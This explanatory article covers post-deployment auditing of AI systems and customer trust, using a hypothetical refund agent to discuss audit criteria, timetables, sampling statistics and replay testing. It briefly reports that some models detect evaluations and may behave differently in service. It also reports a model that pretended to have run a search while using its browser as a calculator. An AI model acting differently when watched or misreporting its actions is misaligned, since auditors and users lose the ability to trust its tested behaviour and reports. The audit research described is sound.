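# Post-deployment auditing of AI systems and its effect on customer trust

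## What a post-deployment audit is and what customer trust means

A post-deployment audit is a documented examination of an AI system that people already use. The auditor compares the system's behaviour with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Some criteria concern performance (does the system do its job?) and some concern ethics (does it treat people fairly and tell them what they need to know?). Companies, regulators and researchers promote such audits partly to catch faults and partly in the hope that customers will trust an audited system more.

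Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, built on a language model, to decide refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the parcel's tracking record, applies the shop's returns policy, and pays or refuses the refund. An auditor would ask ordinary questions about this hypothetical shop.

### Audit, evaluation, monitoring and certification

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far the auditee, the organisation under audit, meets the audit criteria. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach a finding, then draws the audit's conclusion from all the findings. For the refund agent,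 one criterion might be that it never refuses a request the written policy allows. The evidence might be 400 past refusals and their order records. If the policy allowed 14 of those requests, the auditor would record a finding of nonconformity and weigh it with the other findings.

ISO wrote these definitions for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes, so they fit software a little awkwardly. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for given inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. Mökander argues that a workable audit needs both. For example, a shop can have an excellent procedure for reviewing refund decisions while its AI agent still gets them wrong.

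A pre-release evaluation measures a system before customers depend on it, typically on benchmark questions or on past cases that the developers held back from training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system's properties, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance. An evaluation can therefore provide evidence for an audit without being an audit itself.

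Monitoring takes place while the system runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term for any kind of measurement after release and divides it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. In a narrower sense, which makes the contrast with an audit clearer, monitoring is the continuous collection of readings without drawing conclusions from them. The shop's hourly chart of refund approvals is monitoring. If approvals drop by half, someone still has to find out whether the agent broke or a batch of fraudulent claims came in.

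Certification is a step after an audit in which an outside body attests that the company met a standard and may let it display a certification label. A company can pass an audit without being certified.

Researchers use "audit" far more loosely than ISO does. In the scoping review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which covers audits of whole AI systems, most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, criteria varied widely, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) prefers the term "assurance" because "audit" sounds punitive and retrospective. Mökander warns that without a shared meaning, a company's claim that its system has been audited is hard to verify. A customer who reads "independently audited" on a checkout page therefore cannot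 tell what the audit involved.

### Who does the auditing

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation's own staff or people acting on its behalf do the work. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the auditee, often as its customer. If the shop rents its refund agent from a software company and sends people to inspect that company, it is conducting a second-party audit. Government agencies and independent organisations, such as certification bodies, conduct third-party audits.

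Internal auditors typically have the most access to an AI system, but outsiders trust them least. According to Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, internal teams typically have "white-box" access to the model's internals and training data. Trusted third parties usually have "grey-box" access, which covers documents, evaluation protocols and tests under controlled conditions. Outside researchers and civil society groups have "black-box" access, which means they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outside stakeholders and the general public do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because every organisation conducts them differently and seldom shares the results with outsiders. Even so, of the 136 evaluation provisions in *Mapping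 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both.

Outsiders conducted the first audits. Social scientists had run "audit studies" of discrimination since the 1950s. In a 2004 study that Mökander describes, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. Christian Sandvig and colleagues' article *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) started a literature on applying this method to software. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending, and argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that COMPAS satisfied a different definition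 of fairness, and Vadlamani and colleagues treat the dispute as a warning that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that systems for classifying faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues observed that this work came from investigators outside the companies, while practitioners inside still struggled to identify the harms of their own systems before release. They proposed SMACTR, an internal audit framework in which a dedicated team of employees checks a product during development and can inform a decision to abandon it. Professional services firms with roots in financial auditing now sell AI audits too, but the market is young, at least for the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues define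 four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit's conclusion is meant to give. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, and they call for an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them.

### Why a system that passed its tests can fail later

Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. Rao and colleagues add that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so a test only samples its behaviour. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently once in service. A fault can therefore be present at release and go unnoticed. Other faults develop through drift, which is a change in the system's inputs, behaviour or results after release.

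The refund agent could drift in several ways. Its supplier may replace the underlying model, so that an agent that passed in March runs on a different model in May, even though nobody at the shop changed it. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that it was hard to keep up with vendors' releases and check new features against policy before they go live. The software around the model may also change while the model stays the same. For example, an engineer might rewrite the agent's instructions or connect a new payments tool, and the agent might then start refunding delivery charges that the policy excludes.

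Customers also change their behavior. Once a forum post reports that "arrived damaged" gets a refund without a photograph, next month's requests will no longer resemble the test cases. Vadlamani and colleagues list this adaptation to a system's outputs among the reasons pre-release testing falls short. They also list unplanned uses, such as those of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. Outside data can change too. If a courier renames its tracking codes and the agent can no longer read "returned to sender", honest claims begin to fail.

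An audit conclusion goes out of date for the same reasons. Brundage and colleagues think it may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state its validity conditions. These are facts, such as the model version, that must stay true for the conclusion to hold.

### Whose trust, and trust in what

"Customer" covers people in different positions. A consumer chooses the shop and can leave it. A business buyer, such as the shop when it rents the agent, has contracts and perhaps a technical team. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible third-party audits would give such buyers a common reference point and spare each of them from evaluating a system alone. A third group is the people a system makes decisions about, who may have had no choice. A shopper asking for a refund is partly in this group, having chosen the shop but not the agent, while an applicant for welfare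 benefits is entirely in it. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) points out that government caseworkers are the direct users of AI in benefits systems, and that researchers have paid less attention to whether the people seeking benefits trust it.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a definition of trust that is widely used in and beyond management research, where it originated. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...", based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Someone who orders an expensive coat unseen, counting on a refund if it doesn't fit, is vulnerable in this way.

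In their model, trust depends on the truster's general propensity to trust and on three perceptions of the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party can have one of these qualities without the others. The shop's agent might flawlessly apply a policy that the shop wrote to wear claimants down, or the shop might mean well but run an agent that misreads receipts.

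An audit provides better evidence on some of these grounds than on others. Tests bear on ability, and comparing the shop's conduct with its published promises bears on integrity, but it is hard to see what test would establish benevolence. Mayer and colleagues proposed that early in a relationship, people can learn about integrity from third-party sources, and that integrity matters most at that stage. An audit report could be such a source. They proposed this for two parties in an organisation, though, and cautioned that it might not apply in other settings. Their theory also holds that strong controls can inhibit trust, because people may attribute good conduct to the controls. A shopper might buy because an auditor is watching and trust the shop no more than before.

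Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be an object of trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier, for whom trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and Russell Hardin, for whom it requires believing that the trusted person's interests include one's own. If trust needs motives of that kind, an AI system cannot be an object of trust. Researchers studying customers can avoid much of this dispute by asking whom customers trust and, as Mayer and colleagues put it, "trust them to do what?" For example, a shopper may trust the shop to honour returns but doubt the AI agent, and may never have heard of the auditor.

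Trust is a customer's attitude toward a system or company, while trustworthiness is a quality of the system or company itself. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) uses "calibration" for the match between the two. If an audit exposed a bad refund agent and made shoppers wary of it, calibration would improve even though a survey would show a loss of trust.

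Reliance is different again because it is a behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating observed dependence as a sign of trustworthiness, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring reliance separately. Trust and use differed in a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), yet 66% reported using it regularly and on purpose, according to the school's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025).

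*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation, based on interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and did not judge them. Eight students are too few to show how common this pattern is, but they show that it occurs. It is close to guaranteed in the refund case, because if the agent is the only route to a refund, every claimant relies on it whether or not they trust it. The number of claims is therefore not evidence of trust.

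### The chain from audit to trust

The idea that audits earn customers' trust is really a chain of separate claims, and any of them can be false.

1. The audit finds the faults that matter. An auditor with poorly chosen criteria, thin access or an outdated version of the agent may miss them.
2. The auditee fixes the faults. Vadlamani and colleagues note that repairs to a live system have to come quickly, which precludes retraining the full model.
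3. Customers learn of the audit and the repair. Internal results rarely leave the company, and even for third-party audits Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to receive summarised or redacted reports.
4. Customers trust the system more as a result. They may not: the news that an auditor found 14 wrongful refusals could be the first that shoppers hear of any problem.
5. The system deserves the added trust.

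If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only about one case in three. Some links can also hold while others fail, and the worrying case is when customers' trust rises even though the auditor found little or the auditee repaired nothing. Mökander cites Michael Power's thesis in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the primary function of financial auditing is to produce comfort, and adds from the history of safety audits that box-ticking can create a false sense of security. When researchers show people a certification label and ask how much they trust the product, they test only whether news of an audit raises trust. They cannot tell whether a rise is deserved unless they also know how good the product is.

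## Setting the criteria and the timetable

An auditor cannot check whether a refund agent "performs as intended" until the shop has written down what it intended. "Follows ethical guidelines" is also too vague to check. Each phrase has to become an audit criterion, a statement specific enough for evidence to show whether the agent meets it. The shop and the auditor also have to agree how long the audit result will remain valid, because the agent will keep changing after the audit.

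### Four criteria for the refund agent

The shop in the example settles on these:

- The agent decides wrongly in at most 2% of cases.
- Comparable customers from different groups have similar approval rates.
- The agent makes no false statements about customers' rights.
- A customer who wants to reach a human can do so.

Even the error limit, which looks the most straightforward, can be read in several ways. "Wrongly" could mean contrary to the written returns policy, or contrary to what an experienced employee would have done. "Cases" could mean all requests or only refusals. If the auditor finds 14 wrongful refusals among 400 refusals, the agent is wrong in 3.5% of its refusals. But if it refuses one request in five and all its approvals are correct, it is wrong in 0.7% of all requests and passes easily. A shop that worries about honest customers would do better to set separate limits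 for wrongful refusals and wrongful refunds.

Someone also has to choose the 2% limit before the test. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating AI systems and applies it to an invented refund agent. Under this method, evidence can support a claim about a rate only if the evaluator fixed the limit beforehand. Otherwise the shop could see a result of 3% and decide that 3% had been acceptable all along. The limit should depend on how much harm the business can tolerate. Srivastava sets a 10% limit on how often the invented agent completes a refund above its permitted amount when testers try to force one. That limit applies only to a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and a general release would need a far lower figure. The number of decisions the auditor must sample to show that a rate is below the limit is a statistical question for the testing.

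The criterion about false statements is what Srivastava calls a categorical claim, meaning that a single violation refutes it. The auditor needs a written list of the rights in question. These rights will differ between a customer in Lyon and one in Chicago. The list should also state whether leaving a right unmentioned counts as a false statement.

Customers need to be able to reach an employee within a set time, and that employee needs the authority to change the decision. Someone who answers within ten minutes but cannot reverse a refusal is little help. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), the catalogue behind a Swiss certification label, similarly requires that users be able to ask a representative of the provider to review and validate an algorithm's output.

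### What the criteria leave out

The shop uses similar approval rates to measure whether the agent treats customers fairly, but it could have chosen other measures. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, cite a list of more than 20 fairness metrics and point out that some definitions are incompatible with each other. For example, suppose customers in each of two districts make 100 refund requests. The policy allows 80 from the first district and 60 from the second, where the courier is more careful and fewer parcels arrive broken. An agent that makes no mistakes approves 80 and 60, so it fails a test of equal approval rates. To pass, it could approve 70 in each district by refusing ten valid requests in the first and paying ten invalid ones in the second. It would then be wrong in 10% of cases, five times the shop's limit.

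The word "comparable" is meant to prevent this. The auditor compares customers who returned similar goods for similar reasons with similar proof, so the difference between the couriers doesn't affect the result. But deciding what to hold equal is a judgement about fairness. If the shop's staff used to refuse one group too often, and the auditor also matches customers on how many refunds the shop has refused them, the auditor will treat the effect of that old bias as a legitimate difference.

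Numerical criteria leave something out even when everyone agrees on them. Mökander and Floridi cite earlier work arguing that reductive measures of fairness often bear little resemblance to how people experience it, and they repeat Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Based on interviews with 12 members of the public, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports that people thought a subjective criterion such as "fairness" would be hard to convey on a label because its meaning is ambiguous.

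Other guidelines concern the provider's conduct more than the system's output. The Swiss catalogue requires providers to handle complaints promptly, to tell users where an AI system might be unreliable, and to have a policy for reviewing and improving its accuracy. An auditor can check all of this from documents, interviews and complaint files. The provider must also have mechanisms for assessing accuracy, but the catalogue sets no maximum error rate, so someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

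A system can also do harm while meeting every criterion. Srivastava treats this as a separate route to harm that needs its own evidence. For example, an agent that correctly enforces a three-day limit for reporting damage will refuse customers who were on holiday when the parcel came.

### An ethics-based audit at AstraZeneca

Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, as it turned principles into something an auditor could examine. In November 2020 the company published principles for its use of data and AI. Its systems were to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. A compliance document then broke each principle into more specific commitments. Under "fair", the company would endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets and would "treat people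 and communities fairly and equitably". An auditor can look for robust, inclusive datasets, but the second commitment mostly restates the principle.

In the last quarter of 2021 a professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, audited the company against these principles. The auditors reviewed governance across the company and looked more closely at selected AI projects. They interviewed decision-makers and read sample documents, but did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. Mökander and Floridi sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. The researchers disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so their favourable view of the audit warrants some caution.

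Much of the difficulty was organisational. AstraZeneca first had to decide what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians objected to new paperwork for methods they had used for years. The company settled on a list of examples, which excluded a routine statistical test used in data analysis but included an automated test that assigned patients to arms of a clinical trial. The list was practical, but it did not produce an inventory of the company's AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to identify projects for close review.

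The business areas also understood risk differently. Research staff typically thought of patients, and commercial staff of money and contracts. Drafting the principles had taken over six months and embedding them another year, yet when the auditors arrived, staff in some parts of the company still did not know that the compliance document existed. For systems from outside suppliers, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could see all the training data. A shop that rents its refund agent would have the same problem, which is a good reason to write criteria about what the agent does where possible, since the shop can test those without the supplier's help.

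The auditors preferred to measure systems with open-ended questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than a yes-or-no checklist. Mökander and Floridi thought the most fruitful moments came when company experts and auditors argued over how to measure qualities like fairness. Open-ended questions may well uncover more than a checklist would, but two auditors could reach different findings, and an outsider would find it hard to compare one company's result with another's.

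One employee, surprised by the focus on documents, remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI". Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it needs less access to proprietary material and can improve how a company builds later systems. They concede that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what self-learning systems do over time. They did not measure whether any AI system at AstraZeneca behaved better afterwards.

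### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous checks

Fixed dates are the simplest timetable, and they suit things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for matters such as governance and safety culture. Such audits are infrequent because of the time they take. At AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours per audit, quarterly audits would take 8,000 hours a year. Several people at AstraZeneca worried about how much attention went into preparing for the audit as an event, although the approaching date also prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams. For the shop, the main drawback is delay, because a fault that appears in April could keep costing honest customers money until the auditor returns the following March.

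Under a trigger-based timetable, the auditor returns after specific events. A new model, a rewritten returns policy or a run of complaints about the same mistake could each prompt a review, and the auditor need only examine what the event affected. However, someone has to notice and report the event, and that person usually works for the auditee. Gradual drift may not trigger a review, for example when customers learn which phrases get a refund.

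Continuous automated checks can catch some of that drift. Software might run 200 stored refund requests through the agent every night and raise an alarm if its decisions change, while a second program monitors approval rates on live requests. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) argues that AI assurance as a whole should move this way, because audits at a single point in time cannot keep pace with agents that behave unpredictably and may exist only briefly, and because there are too few auditors to review each one. It cites the precedent of cybersecurity, which moved from periodic checklists towards continuous measurement of whether protections work. In its framework, software links each claim to a control and its evidence, records a pass or fail, and combines the results for the whole organisation.

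The evidence for the framework is still thin. Lupo and colleagues gave it a top score on a benchmark they designed and demonstrated it on one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Automated checks also cover only what someone thought to encode, so the 200 stored requests will not include a new kind of claim that first appears next month. When an alarm goes off, a person still has to work out what it means.

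Brundage and colleagues would use all three timetables together, matching each to how quickly its subject changes. Srivastava would also consider how bad a failure could be. For the most serious risks with weak safeguards, Srivastava suggests daily checks of the measurements, a weekly human review, a monthly test of the safeguards and a permission to operate that expires within 90 days. For the mildest risks, monthly checks and an annual review are enough. Srivastava presents these intervals as illustrations, and the hypothesis that allocating effort this way prevents more harm is still untested.

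### When the model changes after the audit

A customer who reads in May that the agent passed an audit in March needs to know whether the result still applies. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certification's validity conditions include the model version, the safety settings and the way the system reaches its users, and that the certification list the changes that require a new evaluation. When one of those changes occurs, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certification until someone has reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification and compare it to aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change has to seek an amendment to its approval.

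It is difficult to decide which changes to an AI system are large enough to require a new audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues report no consensus on an equivalent for AI. AI developers may also update their systems far more often than manufacturers in other regulated industries change their products. The threshold needs to be high enough that certifications don't lapse constantly, but low enough that outdated findings don't stay in force.

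Srivastava proposes a more graduated approach. The evaluator records which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how heavily. A major change to a component invalidates the evidence that depends critically on it. A minor change calls for a retest, and after a small patch a person only has to confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence that doesn't depend on the component remains valid.

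Suppose the auditor reported on 1 March that the shop's refund agent met all four criteria, and the supplier will replace the underlying model on 1 May. Ideally, the supplier tells the shop in April, and the shop tells the auditor. From 1 May, the shop stops saying that the March result describes its current agent.

| Finding on 1 March | Depends on the model? | From 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in at most 2% of cases | Critically | Lapses |
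| Similar approval rates for comparable customers | Critically | Lapses |
| No false statements about customers' rights | Critically | Lapses |
| The agent transfers customers who ask for a human | Critically | Lapses |
| Staff answer within ten minutes and can reverse a refusal | No | Stands |

When a finding lapses, the claim goes back to "unresolved" in Srivastava's scheme, but this does not mean that the agent now fails. Whoever authorised the agent has to decide whether it may keep running. The shop might stay on the old model until the auditor has finished, if the supplier still offers it. It might instead send only 5% of requests to the new model, which limits how many customers a fault can affect but does not protect those it affects. Having employees confirm every refusal would protect those customers better, provided the employees check each case before confirming.

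Meanwhile, the auditor repeats the March tests on the new model and adds recent requests, since customers' behaviour may have changed too. If the agent passes, the auditor issues a new conclusion that states the new version and date. The second round should cost much less than the first because the auditor doesn't have to repeat the checks on staff response times.

The scheme would miss some changes. If a supplier alters a model without renaming it, no validity condition appears to fail, and the shop's best chance of noticing is the nightly run of stored requests. Twenty small patches might also add up to a different agent even though none of them required a retest on its own. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not model this cumulative effect and advises organisations to set a cumulative limit. No one has yet validated the scheme in practice.

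### Audit cycles in use

Apart from timetables set by law, certification schemes already in use rely heavily on audits at fixed intervals. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, launched its Digital Trust Label for digital services in January 2022. Three years later it handed the label over to the testing company that had long been its auditing partner, according to SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025). Scharowski and colleagues (2023) described a process in which a company volunteers for an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A committee double-checks the auditor's report, and the company must fix any nonconformity before it receives the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, which digitalswitzerland, the association that initiated the foundation,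 calls "quality checks". It recommends repeating the full audit when the three years are up.

The catalogue in force since June 2024 has 43 criteria, including several new ones for AI, although SGS's *Digital Trust Label Certification* page still lists 35, along with the three-year term. One criterion in the newer catalogue requires the provider to make the software version easy to find and to publish as much about its AI models as it can share, which could help customers judge whether an audit is out of date.

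ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the management systems that organisations use to govern their AI. Certifiers follow a general rulebook from 2015, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since July 2025 a supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. Between full certification audits, they carry out shorter surveillance audits. The rulebook requires at least one surveillance audit every calendar year except in recertification years, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. IAF, an association of accreditation bodies, confirmed this rule in an answer that also allowed postponements in special circumstances.

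The three-year cycle still applied in 2026. In March, European Accreditation (2026) told certifiers that they could not issue one-year certificates in place of ones that follow the cycle. In April, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation board, still assessed certifiers against the 2015 rulebook and the AI supplement.

Read literally, the rule requiring a surveillance audit "every calendar year" permits one in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months apart. The AI supplement (ISO/IEC, 2025) has clauses on special audits and on suspending or withdrawing a certificate, so a certifier need not always wait for the scheduled date. But certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, so a surveillance auditor at the shop would check whether staff followed a procedure for retesting the refund agent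 in May, and would not have to measure how often the new model turns down a valid request.

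## Testing a system that is already in use

An auditor has to examine the refund agent's decisions to find out how often it turns down valid requests. The auditor can sample real cases, submit pairs of test requests that differ in one detail, run old requests through a new version of the agent, or read documents and interview staff. These methods suit different questions, and which ones the auditor can use depends on what they have access to.

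### Sampling real decisions

The most direct method is to have experienced employees judge a random sample of last month's cases from the order record and the policy, without seeing what the agent decided. The agent's error rate in the sample estimates its error rate for the whole month, including errors on kinds of request that nobody would have thought to test.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a random sample. Customers who received money the shop didn't owe them don't complain, and many customers with a valid claim give up after a refusal. An auditor can still use cases that the shop collected for another purpose if the auditor knows each case's chance of selection. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) corrects for uneven selection by weighting the cases. If the shop reviews every claim above $200 and one in 20 of the rest, each reviewed claim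 of $200 or less counts 20 times. The weighting makes the test slower, and it can't make up for cases that had no chance of selection.

Any sample leaves a margin of error. Statisticians often express it as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. In the earlier example, 14 of 400 refusals were wrongful, a rate of 3.5% with an interval of about 2.1% to 5.8%.

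A sample with no failures still has a margin of error. An auditor might read 300 conversations and find no false statements about customers' rights. If the agent made such statements in 1% of conversations, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the auditor can rule out rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives this upper limit approximately.) At 10,000 requests a month, a 1% rate could mean 100 misinformed customers. The shop's criterion allowed no false statements, so no sample can confirm that the agent meets it.

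The 2% limit on wrong decisions is easier to check. An auditor who finds no errors in 149 cases can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the rate is below 2%. However, an agent that errs in 1% of cases, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. The auditor would do better to plan a larger sample and allow a few errors.

Auditing a system in use requires someone who can tell right decisions from wrong ones. Vadlamani and colleagues list the lack of known correct answers among the main difficulties. For example, a photograph of a broken vase may not show whether the courier or the customer broke it. If a language model judges the decisions to save time, its own mistakes also affect the error count.

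### The four-fifths ratio

The shop also required that comparable customers from different groups have similar approval rates, so it needs a numerical threshold for "similar". It could use the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the rule as an example of regulation that defines fairness, whereas safety still lacks such definitions. Shops don't have to apply the rule to refunds, but it is a convenient threshold.

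For example, the agent approves requests that arrive after the return deadline only in special circumstances. If it approved 200 of 1,000 such requests from one district and 150 of 1,000 comparable ones from another, the approval rates would be 20% and 15%, and the ratio of the second to the first would be 0.75. The interval is usually calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/150 − 1/1,000 + 1/200 − 1/1,000), or about 0.098. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of ln 0.75 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91.

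The interval excludes 1, so there is good evidence that the agent approves a smaller share of requests from the second district. But the interval includes 0.8, so it is still unclear whether the true ratio is below four-fifths. If the rates stayed at 20% and 15%, the auditor would need about 9,000 requests from each district before the whole interval fell below 0.8. The shop and the auditor should therefore agree beforehand on which of them has the burden of proof. With these data, the agent fails if the shop has to show that the ratio is at least 0.8, but passes if the auditor has to show that it is lower.

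They also have to agree on which outcome to count, because a gap of five percentage points can look serious as a ratio of approvals and minor as a ratio of refusals. Approval rates of 20% and 15% have a ratio of 0.75, while the corresponding refusal rates of 80% and 85% have a ratio of 0.94.

An audit generally needs more cases when the result is close to the threshold being tested. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulated an auditor who draws one case at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way, up to a limit of 4,000 cases. The audited models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the auditor had to decide whether the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by more than 5 percentage points. When the true gap was about 17 points, the auditor needed roughly 200 cases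 on average. When it was about 9 points, the average was roughly 2,400, and at least a quarter of the 20 runs were inconclusive. On a second measure, which compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, at least 70% of runs were inconclusive when the gap was about 8 points.

### Paired test requests

A random sample can show that approval rates differ, but not why. To find out why, the auditor can write a refund request and submit it twice, changing only the customer's name. A consistent difference in the decisions must then come from the name. The résumé studies of hiring discrimination relied on the same reasoning.

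The informative pairs are those in which the two decisions differ. Suppose the auditor submits 500 pairs and the agent treats both requests alike in 470 of them. In the other 30, it favours the first name 22 times and the second name 8 times. If names made no difference, each of the 30 would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least this lopsided would occur only 1.6% of the time. The auditor should also submit some pairs of identical requests, since the agent may decide the same request differently each time. If the decisions on identical requests differ about as often, most of the 30 differences are noise, and the name explains only the imbalance between 22 and 8.

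Paired tests cover only the details the auditor thought to vary. The agent might ignore names but refuse more requests from one district because the courier there scans parcels late, and changing the names would not expose that. Paired tests also don't measure how many real customers lost money.

The model may also recognise invented requests as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts were tests. It flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts in each group of conventional tests, but only about 5% of those from real traffic. Many of the tests were exam questions and coding tasks with obvious formatting, so a refund request in a customer's ordinary style would probably be harder to recognise. Auditors can reduce the risk further by building their pairs from real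 past requests.

### Replaying old requests on a new version

When the supplier replaces the model in May, the shop can run March's requests through the new version and compare the decisions. If the two versions disagree on 40 of 1,000 requests, employees can judge those 40 instead of all 1,000. If the new version is wrong in 25 of them and the old version in the other 15, the new version makes ten more errors per 1,000 requests. This method measures only the change in errors, because requests where both versions make the same mistake don't show up as disagreements.

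An update can make a system worse for some customers without changing its overall error rate. Suppose the old and new versions each make 15 errors in 1,000 cases, but errors on damaged goods rise from 1 to 6 while errors on everything else fall from 14 to 9. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes testing each category of risk separately and blocking any update that fails one of the tests. The paper's exploratory tests on several versions of language models showed that targeted tests could reveal declines that overall scores missed.

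In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use, after removing identifying details. They cut off each conversation after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those in real traffic after the newer model's release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare replay with a conventional set of difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

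The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, though it did do better in the categories that changed. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real service. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of one million.

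Replay is harder for an agent that uses tools. The refund agent looks up orders and parcels, and by May the tracking record of a March parcel may have changed or disappeared. Letting an untested version call the live payments system could also send out real money. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to avoid both problems. The software stores the result of every lookup and gives the new model the same results. Any change in the decision then comes from the new model or its randomness. This works as long as the new model looks up the same records. If it checks the customer's earlier returns and the old model didn't, there is no stored result to give it.

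Williams and colleagues tried to fill such gaps in about 120,000 sessions of an internal coding agent by having another language model invent plausible tool results. They then gave a model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

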